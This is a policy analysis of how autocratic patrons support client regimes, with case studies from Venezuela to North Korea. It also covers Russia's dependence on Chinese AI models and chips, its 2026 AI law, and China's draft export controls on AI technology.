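Russia may be willing to share more dangerous technology. On 2 December the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Russian engineers were helping Iran with rocket technology that could lead to intercontinental missiles (The Jerusalem Post, *Russian engineers helping Iran develop ICBMs to target US, report claims*). American officials think a usable weapon is years away. In *Russia’s Partnership With Iran*, Marten and Saivetz (2026) warn against assuming that such cooperation will last. They see deep distrust between the two countries and think Russia could reduce its support, depending on how the wars in Ukraine and Iran develop.

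The Iranian regime was still in power in early December 2026. It had survived the killing of its leader and the first weeks of bombing, apparently when it had the least outside help. Kurlantzick sees the war as evidence that autocrats can survive with the help of other autocrats. Russian drones and missiles probably made it harder for the United States to force a settlement, but nobody has shown that the regime would have fallen without them.

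### The raid on Caracas

On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Nicolás Maduro and his wife in a night raid on Caracas and flew them to New York. Russia's strategic partnership with Venezuela, signed the previous year, included military cooperation but no duty of defence, and China called its relationship with Venezuela "all-weather". ChinaFile's *How Will China Respond to Maduro’s Capture?* (2026) records that Beijing condemned the raid the same day and again at the United Nations two days later. At his first court hearing Maduro insisted he was still president, according to ABC News' *Maduro declares 'I am innocent' and 'still president' in Manhattan court appearance* (2026). 24 Horas' *Rusia exige a Estados Unidos la "liberación inmediata" de Nicolás Maduro* (2026) reports that the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, was still demanding his release in September.

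No patron could have made a difference once the raid had begun, because it was over within hours and Russia and China had no combat forces nearby. They might have deterred the attack in the preceding months, while the United States was openly gathering ships and aircraft in the Caribbean, but they chose not to risk a confrontation there. Cuba, a far weaker partner, took the greatest risk for Maduro by placing its own men around him. They could not save him, and Cuba said that 32 of them died in the raid.

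Maduro's fall did not immediately end the regime. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president. In *Maduro Captured*, written on the day of the raid, Berg (2026) said only time would show whether democracy would return. Foreign governments with loans and oil contracts in Venezuela needed a working relationship with whoever ran the country, so they had little reason to fight for Maduro in particular.

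### Patrons that stayed

In August 2020 hundreds of thousands of Belarusians protested after Alexander Lukashenko claimed to have won 80% of the vote in a presidential election. Belarus belonged to the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led alliance, and to a Union State with Russia, but neither arrangement clearly covered domestic protest. Vladimir Putin announced that he had formed a reserve of police officers who could enter Belarus if the situation got out of control. In September he promised a loan of $1.5 billion. Lukashenko's own police kept beating and arresting protesters, the reserve never crossed the border, and he stayed in power.

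This cost Russia little, and Belarus was a valuable client. It lies between Russia and NATO, and the protesters might have brought in a government less friendly to Moscow. In February 2022 Russian troops used Belarusian territory to attack Ukraine. By 2023, MEMRI notes, the Kremlin was reporting that it had placed nuclear weapons there. Lukashenko had spent years playing Russia off against the West, but after 2020 he had little room to do so.

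In January 2022, protests over fuel prices in Kazakhstan turned into riots and armed clashes in Almaty, the country's largest city. The treaty of the Russian-led Collective Security Treaty Organization provides for help against aggression, so President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said that foreign-trained terrorists were attacking the country, though he never produced convincing evidence. The alliance sent more than 2,000 troops, mostly Russian, who began arriving within a day or so. They guarded airports and other key sites while Kazakh forces did most of the fighting, and they started to leave a week later.

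The soldiers were too few to hold a country the size of Western Europe. They probably helped mainly by showing Kazakh officers and officials that Moscow expected Tokayev to win, while he was also removing his predecessor's allies from the security services. If the police and army will fight only for a government they expect to survive, even a small force can make that government considerably more likely to survive. Russia had picked a case where it could do this in two weeks, without facing a foreign army.

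The same alliance has refused other requests. In 2010 Russia declined to send peacekeepers to Kyrgyzstan during ethnic violence. In 2022 Armenia asked for help after Azerbaijan attacked its territory. This looked much more like the external aggression that the treaty describes, but the alliance sent only a fact-finding mission. Defending Armenia would have meant a conflict with Azerbaijan, and probably a quarrel with Turkey. In these cases, the burdens and risks of helping predict the alliance's behaviour much better than the treaty's wording does.

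Kazakhstan also shows how little a patron can rely on gratitude. Tokayev had needed Russia for two weeks, but no longer did by June 2022. That month, on a stage with Putin in St Petersburg, he refused to recognise the two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine that Russia had recognised as states.

North Korea's support for Russia is the largest military contribution by one autocracy to another in recent years, although North Korea is the smaller partner. It provided 12,000 troops, according to Persuasion. They helped drive Ukrainian forces out of Russia's Kursk region, and South Korea's intelligence service estimated in September 2025 that about 2,000 of them had died.

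North Korea's first troops arrived in Russia in the autumn of 2024, before the two countries' treaty, which included a military assistance clause, came into force. This suggests payment mattered more than legal duty, and North Korea did receive oil, air defence equipment and money, which offset part of the burden of sending troops. Its rulers also face no voters or free press, so soldiers' deaths do them less political harm than they would do an elected government. However, Putin's regime was probably not about to fall, so the deployment does not show that North Korea would fight to save a regime that was.

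### Regimes that outlived their patrons

Cuba depended on the Soviet Union for most of its trade and nearly all its oil. In September 1991 Gorbachev announced, without consulting Fidel Castro, that Soviet troops would leave the island. Soviet subsidies ended when the Soviet Union dissolved, and Cuba's economy shrank by about a third over the next few years. The government rationed food and fuel, let in foreign tourists and legalised the use of dollars. When protests broke out in Havana in August 1994, the government contained them and then allowed some 30,000 people to leave on rafts. Venezuela began supplying cheap oil only in 2000, after the worst of the economic crisis had passed.

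North Korea lost more. From 1991 Moscow demanded hard currency for goods it had previously sold on easy terms, and trade collapsed. Russia also let the 1961 defence treaty lapse in 1996. A famine in the middle of the decade killed at least several hundred thousand people, and probably many more. The founding ruler, Kim Il Sung, died in 1994, just as the famine was beginning, and his son ruled until his own death in 2011. North Korea lost only one of its two patrons, since it kept its treaty with China, which sent food and fuel.

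In Cuba and North Korea, Soviet aid had raised living standards far more than the regime's chance of survival. The security forces in both countries answered to leaders at home, who could feed and pay them first from whatever remained, while ordinary people went hungry. In Afghanistan, Najibullah had bought his militias' loyalty with Soviet goods, and they looked for other backers when the deliveries stopped.

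## Russia's reliance on Chinese technology and its attempts to limit it

Russia protects Belarus and sends drones to Iran, but in technology it has become China's junior partner. Since 2022, it has come to buy most of its sanctioned technology from China or through it, and several of its best-known AI models were developed from Chinese ones. Russian leaders regularly warn against relying on foreigners, but Russia's reliance on China has kept growing.

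### How the dependence grew

In 2014 Russian customers spent about 300 billion rubles on computing infrastructure, roughly 90% of it with foreign vendors, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. Most of the equipment and business software came from the West. After Russia annexed Crimea that year and Western governments imposed their first sanctions, Moscow created a register of Russian software and required state bodies to favor products on it. Progress was slow, and even the digital ministry kept using Microsoft Teams until 2021.

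China was the obvious alternative to Western suppliers. In 2019 Huawei agreed to help the mobile operator MTS start 5G test zones in Russia, and TechCentral quoted deputy prime minister Maxim Akimov as saying that Russia viewed China "not as a threat but a great opportunity". But the German foreign policy institute DGAP (2022) observed that Russia was very reluctant to replace proven Western systems with Chinese ones, which it had serious security concerns about. So Russian officials were already wary of Chinese suppliers when they could still buy from others.

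Russia lost most of that choice when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Microsoft, Oracle and SAP suspended deliveries and support. The Russian companies MCST and Baikal Electronics designed their own processors, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made them, and it stopped shipping at once. In June Taiwan banned exports to Russia of processors faster than 25 megahertz, which covers practically every modern chip. More than 300,000 finished or half-finished processors were stranded in Taiwan. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, admitted that no factory in Russia could make them.

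The Russian government then looked into moving production to two Chinese manufacturers, SMIC and Hua Hong. This would have meant redesigning the chips almost completely. According to The Russia Program, the Chinese companies were unwilling anyway because they feared American secondary sanctions, which punish foreign firms for doing business with a sanctioned country. Huawei may have had the same fear. The Moscow Times (2023) cited reports that Huawei stopped fulfilling its Russian supply contracts in March 2022 without announcing it.

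Other Chinese sellers and middlemen were less cautious. China supplied 90% of Russia's imports of sanctioned technology in 2026, up from about 80% a year earlier, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Moscow Times' *China Now Supplies 90% of Russia’s Sanctioned Tech Imports* (2026). This share may include Western goods, which China also helps Russia obtain indirectly. The share could also have risen without China selling more. For example, if Chinese deliveries stayed at 80 units while everyone else's fell from 20 to 9, China's share would rise from 80% to about 90%. Something like this probably happened, because tighter European sanctions had closed other channels and China's total exports to Russia fell by 3.4% in 2025.

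Russia depends on trade with China far more than China depends on trade with Russia. China supplied 36% of Russia's imports in 2025, while Russia took 2.7% of China's exports, about the same share as Mexico. A study covered by The Moscow Times found that China had raised its prices for exports to Russia of goods with both civilian and military uses. Sellers may be charging more because Russia has nowhere else to buy these goods, or because they risk American sanctions.

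### Building a Russian model on a Chinese one

A large language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it continues a piece of text. A developer who starts from scratch sets the weights at random, then uses thousands of advanced chips to adjust them as the model is trained to predict text, over trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). When a company publishes its weights, another firm can download them and continue the training, so it pays only for the later part.

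In December 2024 the parent company of T-Bank, a large Russian online bank, released two models, T-Lite and T-Pro, which it had openly built on the Qwen 2.5 family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The developer, T-Technologies (2024), estimated that this saves 80–90% of what a company would spend on training from scratch. According to T-Technologies' *T-pro-it-1.0*, the first stage of further training used 100 billion tokens from Russian web pages, books, code and the company's own data, with some English mixed in.

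The next version started from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and *T-pro 2.0* (2025) describes how the bank's engineers adapted it. Qwen3 splits many Russian words into several pieces, called tokens, which makes it slow and expensive to run in Russian. The engineers first replaced 34,000 rarely used entries in its vocabulary with Cyrillic ones, which raised the share of Russian words that need at most two tokens from 38% to 60%.

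They then trained the model on 40 billion tokens of questions and answers, about half of them in Russian. That was about a tenth of one percent of the roughly 36 trillion tokens Alibaba had used to train Qwen3. They used a larger Alibaba model, Qwen3-235B, to rewrite all the answers so that they were consistent. Next they trained the model on about 500,000 polished examples, most of whose answers came from Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese model. Finally, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 100,000 instructions. A scoring model, which the engineers had also made from Qwen3-32B, picked the best and worst answers to each instruction, and the engineers trained T-Pro to prefer the best.

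The bank's published results suggest which abilities this added. GigaChat is the model of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which also calls itself Sber.

| Test | What it measures | Qwen3-32B | T-Pro 2.0 | GigaChat 2 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERA | General knowledge and logic in Russian | 0.582 | 0.660 | 0.670 |
| WildChat Hard Ru | Answers to difficult requests from Russian users | 59.6 | 72.6 | 10.1 |
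| T-Math | Russian school olympiad problems | 0.529 | 0.541 | 0.142 |
| ruAIME 2024 | American competition mathematics, in Russian | 0.706 | 0.704 | 0.102 |
| ruGPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions, in Russian | 0.606 | 0.591 | 0.475 |

T-Pro handles Russian conversation much better than the Alibaba model it was built from, but it is no better at mathematics or science, so its reasoning ability comes almost entirely from Alibaba. The engineers also used a model from another Chinese company, DeepSeek, to grade the conversation test. GigaChat's low mathematics scores are not as bad as they look, because it was not trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also lacked that training, scored only 0.106 on T-Math.

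Yandex, Russia's main search company, has also built on Chinese models. In documentation quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), Yandex says it began one model from the weights of Qwen-2.5-32B. The article adds that starting the newer Alice AI model from Qwen3-235B cut training time by an order of magnitude. The exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested five Russian models and concluded that all except GigaChat were built on Qwen.

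GigaChat's developers have said that DeepSeek V3 inspired their model, and The Moscow Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek's code formed the basis of an earlier version. But a firm that borrows a design still has to train the weights itself, which is the expensive part. Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* describes a later model whose architecture Sber partly designed itself.

None of this required Chinese companies to trust Russia or even take an interest in it. In January 2025 The Moscow Times reported that Chinese labs seemed largely indifferent to the Russian market and cited Sber's description of Qwen as nearly unusable in Russian. Sber was a competitor, but Qwen did handle Russian poorly, and T-Bank improved it without Alibaba's help.

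The Russia Program points out that nobody can switch off a model once a user has downloaded its weights. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, T-Pro would keep working as before. But the bank would have no newer Qwen model to build on and no stronger one to generate its training answers, so T-Pro would slowly fall behind.

### Growing use and a shortage of chips

Russian companies also use Chinese models directly. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) reports that customers of the cloud provider MTS Web Services generated 400 billion tokens with Chinese models between January and June 2026, eleven times the total for all of 2025. Use of Chinese models on Yandex's business platform grew more than fivefold, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Yandex's own models accounted for 54% of the tokens there,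 Qwen for 21.2% and DeepSeek for 13.5%.

Qwen and DeepSeek together accounted for just under 35% of the tokens on Yandex's platform. The share with Chinese origins would be almost 89% if every Yandex model in use had also begun as Qwen, but the true figure is lower because Yandex trained at least one of its smaller models from scratch. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, an American model that users can also download, accounted for another 7.5%. Russian businesses seem to choose models that are cheap, easy to pay for and able to run on servers in Russia, and most of these happen to be Chinese.

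Russia could train more models of its own if it had the chips. American export controls have blocked Nvidia's advanced AI chips since 2022, though for a time smugglers made up part of the shortfall. Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes a machine that a Russian manufacturer presented in December 2025 as the country's most powerful AI platform. It has Intel processors and room for 20 Nvidia accelerators, none of which can be legally exported to Russia. Novaya Gazeta found that grey-market imports of such servers fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026.

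Chinese chips are not an easy substitute, because Chinese manufacturers serve domestic customers first and Russian firms may have to wait years. Sberbank's head, Herman Gref, discussed buying Chinese chips for GigaChat when Putin visited China in May 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia says its AI lacks the brains but excels at traditional values*. If Sberbank gets them, GigaChat, the only major Russian model that did not start from Chinese weights, will run on Chinese hardware.

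Sber's Gref and Yandex's director of AI development, Alexander Krainov, acknowledged at a conference in September 2026 that Russia's AI industry is behind those of China and the United States, according to BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026). Anton Frolov, who runs Sberbank's work on generative AI, estimated that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and perhaps twelve behind the best American ones, mainly for lack of advanced chips (Feshchuk, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*, 2026).

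In December 2025, a research centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics that monitors AI for the government estimated a much larger gap of three to five years. Russia is very unlikely to have closed most of that gap in ten months. The centre was assessing the development of generative AI as a whole, while Frolov was comparing models and promoting one of them. Any comparison of finished models also overstates Russia's own ability, because a model built on last year's Qwen is only slightly behind Qwen when it is released, regardless of what Russian engineers could have built alone.

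### Warnings about foreign suppliers

In the summer of 2022, officials at Russia's digital ministry wrote an internal assessment of the loss of Western suppliers. Bloomberg's *Russian Memo Said War Leaves Moscow Too Reliant on Chinese Tech* reports its contents as European officials described them to reporters the following year. The Russian officials feared that Huawei and other Chinese companies could dominate the Russian market. They thought that depending on Huawei's equipment would endanger the security and reliability of Russian networks and leave less room for Russian producers.

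The assessment suggested quotas on Chinese goods, limits on unbranded equipment, and pressure on Chinese firms to move production to Russia and employ Russians. It also raised the possibility of restricting Huawei's technology. It circulated among several people in the General Staff and on the Security Council, the body of senior officials that Putin leads. Yet Russia was asking for more Chinese technology at the same time. The assessment described four video calls in which the two sides discussed Chinese supplies and investment, and Russian officials had given China a list of the goods they needed.

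This evidence is second-hand. The ministry did not comment, China's foreign ministry said it could not verify the document, and European officials had an interest in publicising strains between Moscow and Beijing. Still, the worries in the document match those DGAP had noted earlier.

In public, Russian leaders speak of foreign suppliers in general. At Sber's annual AI conference in November 2025, Putin said that Russia "cannot allow critical dependence on foreign systems" (TASS, *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*). He was concerned that language models influence how people see the world, and wanted Russian specialists to oversee every stage of training Russia's models. He also wanted national security and intelligence work to use only Russian models, so that the data would stay in the country (Bryanski 2025, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*).

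Putin returned to the subject at the same conference a year later. RIA Novosti's *Путин призвал добиваться независимости ИИ-технологий в России* (2026) quotes him as warning that Russia must not again let somebody press a button and make everything stop working. He thought it just as dangerous for outsiders to use a program secretly for their own ends. He was referring to Russia's experience with its "partners", who at a certain point had simply left, and he plainly meant the Western companies that left in 2022. Kommersant's *Путин* (2026) reports that he also worried that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of people.

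Running a model like T-Pro from downloaded weights on Russian servers addresses some of Putin's three fears better than others. Alibaba cannot switch the model off or see what users type, though hidden behaviour could remain in the weights. Local hosting does little about values, because the model learned most of what it knows from data that Alibaba chose, and later Russian training changes only part of that.

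In July 2026 a Chinese outlet asked Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sberbank executive, what Russia would do if China restricted access to its advanced AI models. He did not expect Russia to be cut off completely, but said access "may simply become more regulated" and that any country with cutting-edge AI would eventually ask how to protect it (AI Alliance, *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks in the event of restrictions*, 2026).

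Vedyakhin also chairs the supervisory board of the AI Alliance, a Russian industry group. He said its members had built their models from the beginning as a "sovereign stack" independent of outside suppliers, and he cited T-Bank's T-Pro as one example of Russian progress. In another statement, the alliance counted T-Pro 2.1 among the foundations of Russia's sovereign AI. Calling T-Pro sovereign is defensible if the word means that Russians control the model and can keep it running, but not if it means that they could have made it without China.

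### The AI law of July 2026

Parliament passed Russia's first law devoted to AI on 8 July 2026, and the government published it on 26 July after Putin signed it. It covers large foundation models, defined as those with at least a billion parameters that can perform many kinds of task at about a human level and serve as a basis for other software. The law creates two privileged categories, sovereign and national models, according to *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a summary by the Moscow law firm Pepeliaev Group.

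| Requirement | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Russian company; the state or a Russian citizen with no other citizenship holds over half the votes | Same |
| Where it runs | Data centres in Russia that a Russian entity owns | Same |
| Content | Officials confirm that it complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | Same |
| Who develops it | A Russian company at every stage | A Russian company sets and modifies the essential characteristics |
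| Foreign parts | The developer must be able to reproduce the whole process, including training | Allowed if they carry an open-source licence |

T-Pro could not be a sovereign model on these terms, because T-Bank cannot repeat the training that Alibaba did. It might qualify as a national model, depending on which characteristics the government decides are essential, because Alibaba chose its basic structure but T-Bank has changed its weights. GigaChat has a better claim to be sovereign. Pepeliaev Group lists no requirement about the origin of the chips, so a sovereign model could apparently run on smuggled Nvidia processors or on Chinese ones.

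The Russian government may specify cases in which only sovereign or national AI models are allowed. These cases are in sensitive areas such as government information systems, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Foreign models remain legal elsewhere. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* that the eventual list of cases could be broader and force more users to give up foreign models.

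Most of the law took effect on 1 September 2026, but the government's power to reserve uses for Russian models begins on 1 March 2027. Systems that contain a large model by then are exempt until 1 September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia. A ministry that installs a foreign model on Russian servers in February 2027 could therefore keep it for five and a half years.

Lawmakers weakened the bill considerably before passing it. The first version covered the whole AI market, included rules for "trusted" models, and set out in detail who would be liable for harm, but they removed all of this. Natalya Kasperskaya, head of the software company InfoWatch and a prominent lobbyist for the sector, complained that the law ignored security and contained no safeguards to make AI trustworthy. She also thought it would entrench the dominance of Sberbank and Yandex.

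### Whom Russia distrusts

The 2022 assessment is the best evidence of distrust aimed at China in particular, since it singles out Huawei and proposes quotas on Chinese goods. The AI law doesn't distinguish between Chinese and other foreign models. A Russian developer may build a national model from Alibaba's weights or from OpenAI's, and if the government reserves a use for Russian models, DeepSeek's own service is excluded along with ChatGPT. Officials have good diplomatic reasons not to name China in public, but lawmakers could have kept Chinese models out of government without naming it, by reserving sensitive work for sovereign models alone. Instead they created the national category, which may let those models in under Russian management.

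Much of the law also looks like ordinary industrial policy. It promises support to Russian developers, lets them train on copyrighted works, and may give them government customers who cannot buy elsewhere. Vedyakhin also sees export opportunities, saying that countries that cannot afford to develop their own AI want someone to adapt a model for them. If lawmakers had been worried mainly about Chinese backdoors, they would probably have kept the rules on trusted models and made them stricter. Russia's policy seems to come mainly from a general fear of foreign suppliers, which it learned when Western suppliers left in 2022 and which Sber and Yandex have used to their advantage.

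This wariness has not reduced Russia's reliance on Chinese technology. According to the 2022 assessment, Russia could put off full-scale agreements with Chinese companies for one or two years while it built up its own industry. Four years later, China's share of Russia's imports of sanctioned technology had reached 90%.

Distrust of China may have affected the form of Russia's dependence. Russian firms run Chinese models in Russian data centres, where the supplier can't cut them off, though sanctions and payment problems would have pushed them to do this even if they trusted China completely. Sber's spending on GigaChat is a clearer sign of distrust. A bank that wanted only a capable model at the lowest price could have started from Qwen, as T-Bank did. Sber has paid for independence, though it also wants to sell GigaChat.

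In 1958 Mao could turn down a jointly owned radio station because China could manage without one. Russian officials object to foreign control for much the same reasons as Mao did, but they have no large supplier other than China for the technology they need. Their distrust has led them to look for arrangements that leave them in control, such as using AI models with open weights. No such arrangement exists for advanced chips, which Russia cannot copy or make. Chinese manufacturers refused to produce Russia's processors, reportedly because they feared American sanctions, not because they distrusted Russia.

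## What China is willing to share and what it can take back

Russian firms can run Chinese models for years without anyone's permission, but only because Chinese companies chose to publish the weights. In 2026 the Chinese government began to consider whether those companies should keep publishing the weights of their best models. The decision matters to any regime that relies on Chinese AI, because a supplier has much more power over some kinds of AI system than over others.

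### Three ways to supply AI

A government can get AI from abroad by downloading a model's weights, paying for access to a model hosted on the supplier's computers, or buying chips and data centres to run whatever models it can find.

| Form of supply | What the client holds | What the supplier can withdraw | How soon the client suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | A full copy of the model | Newer versions | Over months or years, as the copy falls behind |
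| Hosted access | An account | The whole service | At once |
| Chips and data centres | The equipment | Spare parts, software updates, engineers | Gradually, as equipment fails |

Suppose a police ministry gets 10 units of value a month from a Chinese model and would need six months to replace it. If the ministry relies on hosted access and the supplier cuts it off, the ministry loses 60 units. If it has downloaded the weights and the supplier stops releasing new ones, it loses only the improvements it would have received. Say these are worth half a unit in the first month, one in the second and so on, up to three in the sixth. The total loss is then 10.5 units, so a threat to end hosted access is worth almost six times as much to the supplier as a threat to end updates.

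If the supplier stops providing chips, how much the client loses depends on how often its existing chips fail. Without replacements, 77% would still work after five years if 5% broke down each year, and 59% would if 10% did. A data centre run by the supplier's own engineers is closer to hosted access, since they can switch it off or leave.

Downloaded weights also protect a client only if it has computers to run them on. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from an Australian research institute, notes that developers cannot run the model on their own devices and will have to use Moonshot's service or another company's. A small state without enough chips would also have to rely on such a service, even though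 the weights are free.

### The July talks

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had been meeting technology companies for a month about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) lists Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) among the companies and says the commerce ministry was reportedly in charge. The talks covered open and closed models, including some not yet released. Participants also discussed making it a national security offence to leak or steal the technology, according to Nusca's *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (2026).

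Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that officials were considering a more specific option, which would stop foreigners from downloading the weights of the most advanced models but still let them use those models online (TechRepublic, *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, 2026). Companies reportedly warned that tighter controls would slow innovation and make it harder for them to compete abroad.

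This option would move foreign users from downloaded models, which nobody can withdraw, to hosted models, which the supplier can cut off at once. The shift would be gradual because models already downloaded would keep working. But a ministry that wanted the latest model would eventually have to use an account on a Chinese company's server instead of its own copy. This would be especially awkward for Russia, whose new AI law requires sovereign and national models to run in Russian-owned data centres. Russian developers could keep adapting older Chinese weights, but not the newest ones.

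The talks settled nothing. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) describes options ranging from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

### The October draft

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ministries want to ban exports of the core technology behind large models trained on sensitive state data and behind AI agents that serve national defence, core government affairs or key information infrastructure.

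The treatment of other language models depends on how the foreign user gets them. The table is based on the commerce ministry's explanation in Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

| How the technology reaches a foreign user | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online, through an app, a website or a programming interface | No control |
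| As a small model that runs on a device | No control |
| Through open-source releases or papers that are already public | No control |
| Through a new open-source export | May qualify for easier treatment, such as an automatic licence |
| Through a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | May qualify for easier treatment |
| By installing a large model locally abroad, if this transfers restricted technology | Officials can restrict it |

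The ministries did not propose the general block on downloads that the *Financial Times* had described, but they treated hosted access more leniently than local installation. This may not be intended to make customers dependent, since a customer who sends questions to a server never receives the technology, and an export control therefore has less reason to cover it. Still, a foreign government would find hosted access, which a Chinese company can cut off, easier to get than a local installation.

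The draft could also let Beijing block a model before its release or decide who can have it. In July, Trivium China observed that Chinese regulators had no standard way to do either. If companies need a licence to publish advanced weights, even one granted automatically, officials can later stop granting it.

The public consultation closed on 15 November. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register transfers with the commerce ministry, including any they had begun before 16 October but not completed.

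### Would friendly governments be exempt?

The commerce ministry said the revision was not directed at any country, and it explained the controls by type of technology and method of delivery, without separate rules for partners. Licensing officials could still favour Russia over the United States, but a client government cannot plan around an unwritten favour. The outright bans leave less room for favours and cover some of the technology a friendly autocracy might most want. China might still sell such a government a finished system, because the ministry says the controls generally do not apply to products made with the listed technologies.

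The reported motives have more to do with the West than with China's partners. Two people involved in the July discussions said regulators wanted to keep China's advanced technology and star start-ups from "being acquired by the west", according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Trivium China suggests China may also worry that Americans without access to the best American models could use a powerful open Chinese one to attack it. They might also attack a third country, which could then blame China for releasing the model. This could happen soon. ASPI cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open models, both of them Chinese, were as little as four months behind closed ones in offensive hacking.

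But a control meant to keep model weights from Americans would probably keep them from Russians and Iranians too, because weights are so easy to copy. If China gave a restricted model to ten friendly governments, and each had a 95% chance of keeping it secure for a year, the chance that none of them leaked it would be only about 60%. China would have to trust its partners' security services and contractors as well as their intentions. It can avoid this by offering them hosted access, which keeps the weights on Chinese companies' computers.

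Russian companies did not seem alarmed in July. RB.RU's *Китай может ограничить доступ к передовым ИИ-моделям* (2026), which draws on experts at five firms including the mobile operator MTS and the cloud provider Selectel, reported that large companies would switch quickly to other models, while start-ups and firms without their own AI infrastructure would have a harder time. The government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* (2026) ran the story under a headline predicting that limits on foreign models would speed up the development of Russian ones.

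Firms that sell cloud computing have an interest in reassuring their customers, and several of the best-known Russian models are adapted from Chinese ones. Still, the companies were probably right about the short run, because the models they already had would keep working. The Russian trade site CNews (2026) fairly summarized the October draft as letting foreign customers use Chinese AI through clouds and websites while restricting the transfer of the technology. For Russia, this would leave a foreign supplier able to cut off access, with the kind of button that Putin warned about the following month.

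### How much computing China can spare

Even if China trusted its partners completely, it would have few chips to give them. American export controls limit its access to the chips needed to train the most advanced models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), these controls help keep OpenAI and Anthropic in the lead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around them.

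Chinese-made chips only partly fill the gap. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, people who work with Huawei's chips told visiting researchers that the chips were about two generations behind the leading ones. Chinese labs must also spend engineering time adapting their models to them. Huawei tries to compensate by linking as many as 8,192 chips into one system. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese labs still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia-class hardware that they use through partners outside China. A client that expects a steady flow of better Chinese models therefore also relies on equipment China does not control.

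The computing shortage gives China a reason to keep publishing weights, because foreign customers who download them have to find their own computing, while those who use hosted access need the supplier to provide it. On 19 July, two days after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers, and ASPI thinks limited computing was probably one cause. A foreign government could not have signed up that week, even though nobody had decided to cut it off.

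Blocking downloads would shift more of this demand to Chinese companies' computers. The companies might welcome some of it, because text models earn little inside China and, according to Graylin, foreign use has become their main source of growth. The easier licensing for Chinese-run data centres abroad could help them serve these customers.

Scarcity also makes it hard to tell how much China distrusts its partners. If a Russian bank asks for 10,000 Huawei chips and gets none, the reason may be that Chinese officials fear what Russia would do with them, or that Alibaba was ahead in the queue. If the shortage is the main reason, sales to partners should rise as Huawei produces more. If sales stay low after Chinese firms have all the chips they want, distrust or fear of American sanctions would be a better explanation.

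### What China still gives away

Chinese companies kept releasing open models during and after the July talks. Alibaba had kept its Qwen-3.7 model closed, but on 19 July it announced that the next version would be open. Leaders of Chinese labs told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to stop publishing weights. Graylin offered three ways to reconcile their account with the news reports: officials had not yet told the labs, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed models. The October draft best fits the third explanation, since it would make licences easier to get for open-source exports.

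Publishing weights has also served China well. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission of the US Congress, counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen by March. Wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Ending foreign downloads would put this cycle at risk, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that it would make Chinese models less attractive around the world. Semafor makes a similar point about poorer countries, to which Beijing presents its open models as a tool for development. A client has better reason to rely on this self-interest than on a promise of friendship, at least while China is trying to win users from American companies.

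China's policy on open models could still change. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond DeepSeek* that government support had contributed substantially to the success of these models, but saw no guarantee that the support would continue. In Shanghai, President Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness", which many took as a commitment to open models. ASPI traces the phrase to a 2017 policy document, where it refers broadly to sharing research and technology, and argues that the phrase is vague enough to let China withhold its most advanced models.

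Xi also announced 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries. China cannot take back what these trainees learn, just as the Soviet Union could not take back what its experts had taught Chinese physicists before 1960. But the number is small. Even if only the countries in China's new AI organisation shared the places, each would get about 27 a year. Training people on Chinese systems may also make it harder for their governments to switch suppliers later.

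### The World AI Cooperation Organization

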